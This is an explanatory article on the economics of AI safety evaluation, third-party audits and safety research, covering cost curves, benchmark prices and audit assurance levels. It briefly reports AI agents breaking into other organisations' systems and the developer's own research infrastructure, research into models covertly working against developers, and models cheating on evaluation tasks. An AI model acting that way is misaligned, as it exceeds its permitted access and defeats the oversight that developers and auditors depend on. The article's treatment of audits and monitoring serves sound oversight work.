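# Economies of scale in AI safety research and the market for third-party evaluation and audits

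## What is being bought, and what is meant by scale?

Companies that train AI models spend money and staff time finding out what a model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold. They can do this safety work themselves, pay an outside organisation to do it, or leave it undone. The choice depends a good deal on cost, and the cost per model depends on how many models the same work can serve. Economists who study firms and markets have tools for this kind of problem, which they developed mostly by studying factories.

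In September 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, the leading developers promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledge, but OpenAI's first agreements in November gave evaluators less access than that, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Six companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year.

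### Kinds of safety work

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 16 experts for *Under the radar?* (2024) and found no consensus on what "evaluation" covers. Some people use the word only for tests of a model and its outputs, while others include studies of the model's effects on users and society. The institute also called "audit" a contested term. The narrower meaning of evaluation is more useful for questions of cost, because tests of a model can be counted.

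**Safety research** is work to find out how to make models safe, and it produces knowledge or techniques. In November 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement with Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training to look for the sources of unwanted behaviour, and will publish their findings.

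An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on a standing set of software tasks. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. Evaluators like to have versions with few safeguards because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

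A common form of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score and compare models.

**Red-teaming** is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, in which testers act as attackers and change their approach as they learn. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the team found two new security weaknesses and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. Further work, of a kind that a benchmark would not have included, showed that an attacker could use them.

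An **audit** is an outside check of a developer's safety claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two activities. Verification determines whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used in training. Evaluation, which the paper defines more broadly than testing a model, measures the company's systems and practices against a standard.

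Full audits of this kind are still rare, but some existing work comes close. In October 2025, METR published a review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download (METR, 2025). METR did not test the model itself, but it made recommendations about OpenAI's procedure, including that OpenAI state clear criteria for the capability thresholds in its safety policy. OpenAI then listed which recommendations it had applied, and why.

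**Assurance** is the wider business of giving other people justified confidence in a system, and it includes audits, testing, certification and advice. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance services, as its chief executive disclosed when she criticised the White House accord (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Assurance is much older than AI. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the first TÜV inspection body.

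Real contracts mix these categories. OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of four independent assessors, but the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, so the arrangement is closer to purchased research than to an audit.

### Who does the work

An outsider will interpret the same test differently depending on who ran it. **First-party** work is done by a developer on its own models. **Second-party** work is done by a customer, such as a bank that tries out a model before giving it to its staff. **Third-party** work is done by an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer. Each of the accord's signatories promised to form an internal team to monitor model safety, which is a first-party check, and to hire an external auditor, which is a third-party check, by 31 December 2026. The deadline comes from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor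 model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Each position has a weakness. A developer's staff can see everything, but they have a stake in the answer. Third parties are more credible but, as Brundage and colleagues point out, often lack the access they need to assess the risk. A customer has good reason to want the truth about the product, but usually has neither the access nor the specialists to find it.

Second-party work is also wasteful, because a hundred customers who each build their own test of the same model pay a hundred times for much the same thing. Brundage and colleagues say one advantage of auditing is that companies and government agencies could rely on a single shared assessment.

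Third-party evaluators vary in how independent they are. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), about evaluators who work inside a developer. Its signatories want no frontier developer to own or govern such an evaluator, or to have other significant business with it, and they rule out any payment that depends on the findings. At least one arrangement seems hard to reconcile with these conditions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses.

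### Fixed cost, marginal cost and the average

A **fixed cost** does not depend on how many units a firm produces. The textbook CORE Econ, in *Economies of scale and the cost advantages of large-scale production*, lists research and development, product design and patents as examples. **Marginal cost** is the cost of producing one more unit.

In an example from an encyclopedia entry on *Economies of Scale*, a print shop spends $55 to set up the press, whatever the length of the run. That adds 11 cents to the cost of each copy in a run of 500 and about half a cent in a run of 10,000.

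Evaluation has a similar structure. Before testing the first model, somebody has to decide what to measure, write the tasks, build the software that runs them and check that the scores are valid. Each further model needs computing power and staff time, and the staff time can be considerable. According to NPR, AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

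Let F be the fixed cost, c the cost of one more unit and q the number of units. Total cost is F + cq. Dividing by q gives the average cost:

AC(q) = F/q + c

F/q shrinks as q grows, so average cost falls towards c but never reaches it. Economists call this fall in average cost as output rises **economies of scale**. The formula is the simplest case because it treats c as constant.

Suppose a test suite costs $1 million to build and $50,000 to run on each model. These invented figures only illustrate the shape of the cost curve.

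| Models evaluated (q) | Share of fixed cost per model | Average cost per model | Excess over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | 2,000% |
| 10 | $100,000 | $150,000 | 200% |
| 40 | $25,000 | $75,000 | 50% |
| 100 | $10,000 | $60,000 | 20% |
| 200 | $5,000 | $55,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $51,000 | 2% |

Most of the saving comes with the first few models. Going from one model to ten cuts the average cost by $900,000, while going from 200 to 1,000 cuts it by only $4,000.

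### Minimum efficient scale

**Minimum efficient scale** is the smallest output at which average cost is close to its lowest level. "Close" needs a number, and 10% is a reasonable choice. Average cost is within 10% of c when the fixed cost per unit is no more than a tenth of c:

F/q ≤ 0.1c, and therefore q ≥ F/(0.1c)

The threshold is q = F/(0.1c), or ten times the ratio of fixed to marginal cost. For the invented test suite, this is 1,000,000/5,000 = 200 models. Raising the tolerance from 10% to 20% would halve the threshold to 100, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

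Economies of scale depend more on the ratio of fixed cost to cost per model than on the total cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a red-teaming exercise needs $50,000 of preparation and $200,000 of expert labour for every model. It costs more than the test suite at any volume above about six models, but it reaches minimum efficient scale at 2.5 models, or three in practice. A developer with three models to test would therefore gain almost nothing by pooling that work with others. Whether real benchmarks and real red-teaming differ this sharply is an empirical question, although the Ada Lovelace Institute lists expense and the difficulty of recruiting experts among red-teaming's drawbacks.

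In the main article on the subject in the same encyclopedia, the economist Joe S. Bain traced economies of large plants to indivisibility, meaning that some specialised inputs come only in certain sizes. A small developer likewise cannot easily hire a tenth of a biosecurity team. Bain distinguished these real savings from "pecuniary" ones, where a large buyer gets a lower price. A frontier developer that pays less for computing power because it buys so much has an advantage over its smaller rivals, but the discount saves society no resources.

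Bain then compared minimum efficient scale with the size of the market to see roughly how many efficient firms the market had room for. In a sample of 20 American manufacturing industries in the early 1950s, economies of large plants were very important in two, moderately important in five and relatively unimportant in nine. Bain lacked the information to classify the other four. How steeply costs rose below the efficient size also mattered, and plants a half to a quarter of that size had significantly higher costs in only about 40% of the industries.

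Under the formula above, a producer at half the minimum efficient scale has an average cost of 1.2c, about 9% more than a producer at the threshold. At a quarter of that scale, the average cost is 1.4c, or 27% more. A firm might survive those handicaps. The handicap is much larger for a developer that builds the test suite for two models of its own, because its average cost is $550,000, or eleven times c.

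Tests also wear out faster than factories. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well because it has seen the answers. So q should count only the models that a test can serve while it is still informative. If the hypothetical suite lasted one year, and only 40 models a year needed it, even a monopolist would have to charge $75,000 to break even.

### Economies of scope

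A firm can also save by making different things together. **Economies of scope** exist when joint production is cheaper than separate production, a definition that KBManage's *Economies of Scale and Scope* takes from the OECD. If C(x, y) is the cost of producing x units of one product and y of another, the condition is:

C(x, y) < C(x, 0) + C(0, y)

The Goodfire agreement is a likely case of safety work overlapping with ordinary engineering. Tools that show what is happening inside a model during training help engineers to debug it and to find out whether it is learning dangerous behaviour. A company that already has them for debugging can do some of the safety work for less, which favours doing it in-house. Outside evaluators can make a different saving, because an auditor who works with several developers can recognise at one company a problem already seen at another, which no developer's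 internal team is placed to do.

Growth also adds costs, because a larger firm needs more layers of supervision. CORE Econ gives buying components from outside as one response. Large developers may therefore have reason to buy safety work, even where their volume would justify doing it themselves.

### The central question

A small developer is a company that trains or substantially modifies models but lacks a frontier developer's revenue, staff and computing power. It may have only one or two models a year to test. If the minimum efficient scale of safety work is small, the company can do the work itself at a tolerable cost. If the scale is large, the company must buy the work, share it with others or go without.

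Developers can also buy evaluations from a vendor instead of sharing the fixed cost, F, among themselves as the German boiler owners did. In February 2025, Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, announced a partnership with the US government's AI safety institute in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. It said model builders "of all sizes" would be able to test a model once and pass the results to safety institutes in several countries. Scale was describing its own product, but the economic logic is sound because a seller with many customers can spread F over all of them.

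Buying an audit from a third party works only if someone can sell it at the quality the buyer needs, and the cost depends on that quality. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer provides. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. Costs rise with the level because the auditors check more for themselves. A low price for a shallow audit therefore doesn't show that a small developer could afford a deep one, or that anyone has the staff and access to provide it.

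## What does an evaluation cost, and does the cost fall with volume?

Running a published benchmark on one more model can cost less than $100 or more than $10,000 in computing power. An audit of a frontier developer probably costs at least several hundred thousand dollars. Most of the benchmark's cost is computing, while most of the audit's cost is skilled people's time, and these two costs change differently as volume grows.

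### What the money pays for

An evaluator has seven main costs. Some arise once for each test suite, while others return with every model.

| Cost | How often the evaluator pays it |
|---|---|
| Designing the tasks | Once per suite |
| Measuring how well people do on them | Once per suite |
| Software to run the tests | Once, plus repairs when a new model needs different handling |
| Secure facilities | Partly once, partly for each developer |
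| Getting a model's best performance, known as elicitation | For each model |
| Computing power | For each model, and again for each repeat |
| Expert analysis of the results | For each model |

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate several of these costs in dollars. The benchmark tests how well a model designs experiments for AI research, and each of its eight tasks took about 30 hours to design and build. To find out what a good score was, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers, at least two for each task, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average. If each expert made one attempt, the human baseline cost about $219,000. Pricing the designers' time at the experts' rate of $119 an hour adds only about $29,000 for the tasks.

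The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282 per attempt, so six attempts at each of the eight tasks would cost about $13,500 per model. These figures leave out the software and the staff time spent on analysis. Counting only the remaining costs, the fixed cost is about 18 times the cost of testing one more model, and the minimum efficient scale is about 183 models, compared with the 20 that Jaffe and Sherburn tested.

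The staff time that recurs with each model is harder to price, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work. METR's suite measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a human. When a new model arrives, staff arrange access and learn how it behaves. They then use a small set of practice tasks to choose and adjust a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. The main test of about 1,000 runs takes a day in theory, but longer in practice because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Several people then check the runs in which the model may have cheated. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

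Secure facilities fall between the two groups. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in environments that protect the developer's secrets and stop the developer from watching the tests. An evaluator can reuse the general design, but somebody has to adapt it to each developer's systems. OpenMined, which makes software for analysing private data, has tried a version with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

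### Running costs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) give the best-known public figures on evaluation costs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The project involved 21,730 attempts at tasks and cost about $40,000. Averaged over the models, the cheapest benchmark cost $13 per evaluation and the most expensive, which requires a model to use live websites, cost over $450. They did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on the most expensive benchmark because they expected that evaluation to cost about $20,000.

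In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used the same project's records to calculate the cost of evaluating a single agent, meaning one model with one scaffold. The median was roughly $800 for eight benchmarks, though the paper itemises only seven, whose medians add up to $790. Costs varied widely with the model and the scaffold, from $0.08 to $32 per task on one set of coding problems.

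The costs of later benchmarks vary just as widely. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of accounting work for construction firms, costs about $35 to $57 to rerun on a frontier model. *EarthVerse* (2026), on earth science and natural hazards, cost $43 with the cheapest model and $3,272 with the most expensive. For *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected costs in June 2026 for three frontier models on five software benchmarks. One pass over a benchmark cost between $64 and $2,270. *AutoformBench* (2026) gave nine models 341 tasks in advanced mathematics, at a total cost of $125,606, or about $14,000 per model.

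Most of these figures cover only one attempt at each task, which is weak evidence about a system that may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that eight attempts per task would have raised the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Elicitation can raise the cost further. An agent's score depends on how much the evaluator lets it spend (METR, 2026), so every evaluator has to choose a budget. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, the total cost rose by 53%. Its measured efficiency rose by 38%, although the margin of error on that gain included zero. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning brought no improvement in 21 of 36 comparisons. An evaluator who needs to know the most a model can do has to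 pay for the extra effort before finding out whether it helps.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined token prices with benchmark records from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Across all the models in the data, the cost of a benchmark run stayed flat or increased. The evidence for software engineering is thin, with only 21 price observations, but later prices clearly show the general pattern. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares models, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task on its index and scored one point below Claude Fable 5, which cost $2.75.

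Safety evaluators mostly want to test the newest and most capable models, so they benefit least from the fall in prices. A small developer whose model matches last year's best models benefits much more.

Even so, staff time may make up more of the recurring cost than computing does. If two people spent two weeks on a model at $119 an hour each, their time would cost about $19,000, more than any of the per-model averages above.

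### What an audit costs

The prices that Brundage and colleagues give for their four AI Assurance Levels are estimates, not quotes from firms that sell the service.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
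| AAL-2 | Several months | Some of the system's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff in several departments | Problems in areas outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | The internals of every model, all training data, any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
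| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware, tamper-evident logs, facilities at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditors run their own tests but trust much of what the company tells them. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, read its records of how it decided to release the model, and check that the model on sale is the one they examined. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting. AAL-3 auditors watch major training runs and releases as they happen. AAL-4 auditors draw on the verification of arms control treaties and assume that the company may be trying hard to cheat.

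Brundage and colleagues say that their figures carry "very high uncertainty" and depend on the scope of the work. When they wrote, auditors had carried out only early pilots at AAL-1, and AAL-2 still needed agreed methods and ways to protect companies' secrets, so there was little actual spending to base estimates on. They also expect that automation and reuse of infrastructure could make audits cheaper, but that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the consequences of a missed problem grow.

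The estimate for AAL-1 is at least plausible. At $119 an hour, $300,000 pays for about 2,500 hours, or roughly five people for three months, before overheads and computing. Most of their work is specific to one company. They can reuse the tests for the next client, but they have to read new documents and interview new staff.

### How far volume lowers the cost

As a made-up example, suppose a test suite costs $2 million to build and $50,000 to run on each model, including staff time. The average cost per model is $2.05 million if the suite is run on one model, $250,000 if it is run on ten and $100,000 if it is run on forty. The average doesn't come within 10% of the $50,000 running cost until 400 models, which is the minimum efficient scale.

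Far fewer frontier models than that are released in a year. In the twelve months to 8 May 2026, METR added 16 named models and some from the Chinese Qwen family to its record of measurements, and it listed three recent releases that it had not measured. This is only a rough guide to the total, because METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. By July 2026, six companies had models that scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, where the top score was 60. Twenty to forty frontier releases a year is a reasonable guess, and at forty a year the suite would need ten years to reach its minimum efficient scale.

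In this example a single builder is always cheapest, because a second suite adds $2 million whatever the volume. That raises the total bill by half for 40 models (from $4 million to $6 million), but by only 9% for 400 models (from $22 million to $24 million).

A second builder could still pay for itself if it lowered the running cost, perhaps because the first had more work than it could manage well. With forty models to evaluate, it would have to save more than $50,000 on each, which is the entire running cost. With 400 models, saving just over $5,000 on each would be enough. So there are too few frontier models for any plausible gain in efficiency to cover the cost of building the same suite twice.

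A second evaluation suite might be worth $2 million as a check on the first, even though using only one is cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for their runs on one customer-service benchmark when they found that the scaffold contained examples from the test. If every developer depended on one suite, a flaw like that would distort every result, and there would be no second set of scores to compare.

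The minimum efficient scale can also be misleading when the sums are small. If a benchmark like *CFAgentBench* had cost $10,000 to build (an invented figure) and $57 per model to run, it would reach minimum efficient scale at about 1,750 models. Yet a developer with one model could pay the $10,000 alone. Sharing the fixed cost matters when it is large compared with both the developer's budget and the running cost.

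### What changes the result

Real suites differ from the example in several ways. The table shows how each difference would affect the cost if forty models a year needed testing and the original suite lasted one year. The sizes of the changes are invented too.

| Change to the example | Average cost per model | Minimum efficient scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 400 models |
| The suite lasts six months | $150,000 | 400 models |
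| Each model needs $200,000 of company-specific work | $300,000 | 80 models |
| Free software saves $400,000 of the building cost | $90,000 | 320 models |
| A cheaper test design halves the running cost | $75,000 | 800 models |

**Tests go out of date.** METR (2026) released an enlarged task suite in January 2026 and acknowledged that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the latest models. In its progress report for February, METR called the suite "nearly saturated". By May, it was warning that its measurements were unreliable for models that could do tasks longer than 16 hours. Commercial testers have the same problem. Artificial Analysis published version 4.1 of its index in June 2026 and had reached version 4.3 by September, as part of a gradual move to version 5.

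Each evaluation costs more when a suite lasts only a few months. If anything, this strengthens the case for a single builder, since two builders would both have to replace their suites that often.

Cheaper ways to write tasks could ease this problem. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents reason about what others know, used models to generate its tasks. Automatic checks rejected most of the candidates, and each accepted task cost $9.70, including the cost of the failed candidates. That figure covers only model usage fees, not the work of designing the process. The method also requires software that can verify the tasks. It would not have saved Jaffe and Sherburn the cost of their human experts, which made up most of their measurable fixed cost.

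**Audits need work specific to each company.** This has the largest effect in the table. If each model needs $200,000 of such work, the average cost per model falls to $450,000 at ten models and $300,000 at forty, but never below $250,000. A large audit firm would have only a modest cost advantage over one with 80 clients. Scale therefore helps much more in building tests than in auditing companies, and a low-cost supplier of tests could serve many audit firms.

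Repeat audits of the same company may cost less because the auditors already know it. A small developer that needs only one audit wouldn't get this saving.

**Shared software removes part of the fixed cost.** The UK government's AI Security Institute offers Inspect, a free program for running evaluations and recording the results. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a collection of ready-made tests that use Inspect. Kapoor and colleagues also released their software. They report that setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week without it and now takes hours.

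Saving a week of one person's time is worth about $5,000 at $119 an hour, which is small compared with the $219,000 cost of a human baseline. The saving is larger for a newcomer that would otherwise have to build a whole system. Kapoor and colleagues had to write from scratch the software that spreads tests across hundreds of rented machines, which they call a significant engineering project. Free software spares every later evaluator that expense, so it helps small evaluators more than large ones. It doesn't lower the price of computing. In April 2025, the hardest part of one general test of AI assistants cost an estimated $1,265 to run on GPT-4.5 and $9.37 on DeepSeek-R1, using the same free software.

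Sharing results would save more than sharing software. As Hugging Face points out, a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has created a common format for results and a tool that converts Inspect's records into it. All of them could then use the results of one run, at least for public models and public tests. Dangerous-capability tests on unreleased models will probably remain private.

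**Cheaper test designs cut the running cost.** They lower the average cost but, as the table shows, raise the minimum efficient scale.

The savings are greatest for older tests made of separate questions. Hugging Face cites research in which evaluators got nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computing. For tests of agents, which may take dozens of steps on each task, computing falls by a factor of only about 2 to 3.5.

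One way to cut costs is to stop a run once its outcome is clear. Shi and colleagues trained two small programs on records of earlier agents, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. Stopping runs early based on these predictions removed 13% to 26% of the steps on three benchmarks. The predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time, and agents' overall success rates changed by only one or two percentage points on average.

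Another is to drop the least informative tasks. A task gives the most information about an agent's ability when the agent has a 50% chance of passing it. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had passed, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of the agents. When the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, the best selection methods in the study still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but their predictions of the agents' actual scores were much worse.

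Both methods need records of many earlier runs. Public leaderboards provide these for public benchmarks, but only the evaluator has them for a private safety test. An evaluator with many customers can therefore use these methods to cut costs when a newcomer cannot.

Ranking is also the wrong goal for much safety work, because a safety evaluator usually needs to know whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, and that requires the actual score. In *AutoformBench*, nearly a quarter of the money went on 59 tasks that none of the nine models solved. Ndzomga's filter would remove all of them, but an evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities would want to keep such tasks, because the first model to solve one has done something new.

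## Does safety research need to be done on a large scale?

The minimum scale for safety research depends on the type of research, and access is often harder to get than money. One person can do useful theoretical work on an ordinary salary, but studying how training shaped a frontier model takes a team inside the company that trained it.

### The smallest workable project

The figures in this table are order-of-magnitude estimates for a project lasting a few months.

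| Type of research | Smallest team | Computing cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | One person | Almost nothing | Published papers |
| Experiments on small or open-weight models | One to five people | $1,000–$50,000 | Downloadable models or ordinary paid accounts |
| Interpretability on large models | Three to six people | $50,000–$500,000 | The model's weights and internal activity |
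| Work on frontier training runs or internal data | About six people, plus help from the developer's staff | Up to millions of dollars | Unreleased models, training data and internal logs |

Theoretical research needs little besides time and someone to check the argument. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a mathematical model of when AI could replace human researchers, has a single author. It is closer to economics than to the design of safe systems, but theoretical work on safe design needs much the same resources.

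Experiments on public models cost more, but a university group can still afford them. For AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a core team of five at Princeton, with co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for model fees and computing power. The team then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. That time would cost at least about $12,000 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn paid their experts.

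That team rented frontier models. Experiments on small open-weight models, which anyone can download, can be even cheaper. At an assumed $2.50 an hour per chip, eight chips cost about $3,400 a week. Reusing other people's data costs even less. Ndzomga, for example, worked alone with records of runs that Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for. However, research on small models may miss behaviours that appear only in more capable ones.

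Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and enough chips to hold them all at once. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with a trillion weights needs at least 25 such chips, or about 32 with room for the calculations. Renting 32 chips for a month costs about $58,000 at the same assumed price. A small research group could raise that sum, but it would still need the developer's agreement to get a closed model's weights, which is why Goodfire's researchers are working inside OpenAI.

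Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI gives a rough idea of the minimum scale for work on internal data. According to thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside the company for four months. They will investigate whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behavior. OpenAI is providing unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, monitoring records and computing power. At $119 an hour, the team's time alone would be worth about $460,000.

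Some safety research is too large for any visiting team to manage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company shut down and then restricted part of its training system in July after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Over the next two and a half weeks, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements. An outside group would not have had the models or the training system to test.

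### Adding researchers

Growth economists describe research with a production function that goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. One version is:

new knowledge = δ · L^λ · A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is existing knowledge and δ is a constant for research productivity. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. According to *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004), φ is positive if earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and negative if the easiest discoveries are made first, leaving harder ones for later.

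The exponent λ measures how research output changes with the number of people working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is lower, they produce less than twice as much because they partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

| λ | Output with twice the researchers | Output with ten times the researchers | Output per researcher at ten times | Researchers needed to double output |
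|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 100% | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 5.6 times | 56% | 2.5 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 25% | 5.7 times |

Both lower values come from published work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75 for the whole economy, but notes that λ is hard to estimate. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, cites an estimate of about 0.4 for developers of the chess program Stockfish. *GATE* lowers this to 0.14 for spending, because a bigger budget doesn't bring in proportionally more labour. At 0.14, doubling the budget speeds up progress by only about 10%.

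The Stockfish estimate comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which warns that such estimates can be weak. In many fields, no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort. So λ is probably below 1 in safety research too, but a precise value borrowed from chess or the whole economy would be a guess.

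A low λ favours steady funding over a rush. With λ at 0.75 and existing knowledge held constant, ten researchers working for ten years produce 78% more than a hundred working for one year, although both programmes use 100 researcher-years. The slow programme would do even better if its later researchers could build on its earlier results. But safety research has deadlines. A method that arrives nine years after a dangerous model is of little use for that model, so a funder in a hurry may reasonably accept the duplicated work.

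### Large and small teams

The equation counts researchers without considering how they are grouped. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They used a "disruption index", which for a paper can be written as:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 suggests that the paper displaced earlier work, and a score near −1 suggests that it built on it.

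Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one member to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when they compared the same scientist's work in teams of different sizes and adjusted for the subject.

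*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) challenged this famous finding. Larger teams cite more references, and a longer list makes it more likely that a later paper will cite one of them, which lowers the disruption score. When Huang and Xie randomly removed references until teams of all sizes had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size. They then proposed a measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Across 47 million papers, this measure averaged 0.19 for solo authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

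Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). Wu was the lead author of the original study. They point out that the new measure gives nearly every important paper a positive score, because a paper can't score negatively against a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself. The new measure classed as disruptive 106 of the 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the old index classed as developing earlier work. Among papers with equally long reference lists, papers by larger teams were still more likely to be in the 5% that most strongly developed earlier work.

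The reply seriously weakens the case for the new measure, but it doesn't fully restore the old conclusion. Large teams may write more of the papers that strongly develop earlier work even if small teams don't write more of the disruptive ones. Neither side shows that team size itself causes the difference.

There are further reasons not to rely on these results for AI safety. The 2017 study found exceptions in computing and engineering, where researchers publish mainly at conferences that its database did not include. Author counts are also a poor measure of an organisation's scale, since two authors at a frontier developer may depend on software and computing that hundreds of colleagues maintain. Wu and colleagues found that small teams with funding from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, so a funder can't assume that small grants will produce original work.

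### Scale for the firm and for society

Society can benefit from scale even when no individual firm has economies of scale, because many people can use the same discovery. Economists call ideas nonrival goods because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Any number of developers can use a published training method, whereas a chip can run only a limited number of experiments at once.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a safety method costs $5 million to develop and is worth $1 million to each of ten developers. Together they gain $10 million, so the research is worth doing. But no single developer would pay $5 million for a benefit of $1 million, and each would prefer to wait for another to publish. If all ten developed the method separately in secret, they would spend $50 million on research society needed done only once.

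Competition doesn't solve this problem. Jones shows that if a competitive firm pays its workers and other ordinary inputs what they add to output, nothing is left to pay for ideas. The money has to come from another source, such as public funding, philanthropy, or profits from a method kept secret. Secrecy gives a developer a reason to invest, but it prevents other developers from using the method.

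A very large developer has less of a free-rider problem. If the method were worth $6 million to one company, that company would pay for it alone, and smaller developers would benefit if the company published it. The market share of the largest developers may therefore affect the supply of safety research more than how efficiently they produce it.

Using a published method still requires skilled people to understand it and adapt it to a particular model, and the time they spend working for one developer isn't available to another. A small developer may be able to read every published safety paper and still lack anyone who can apply them.

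### Safety and capabilities work in one company

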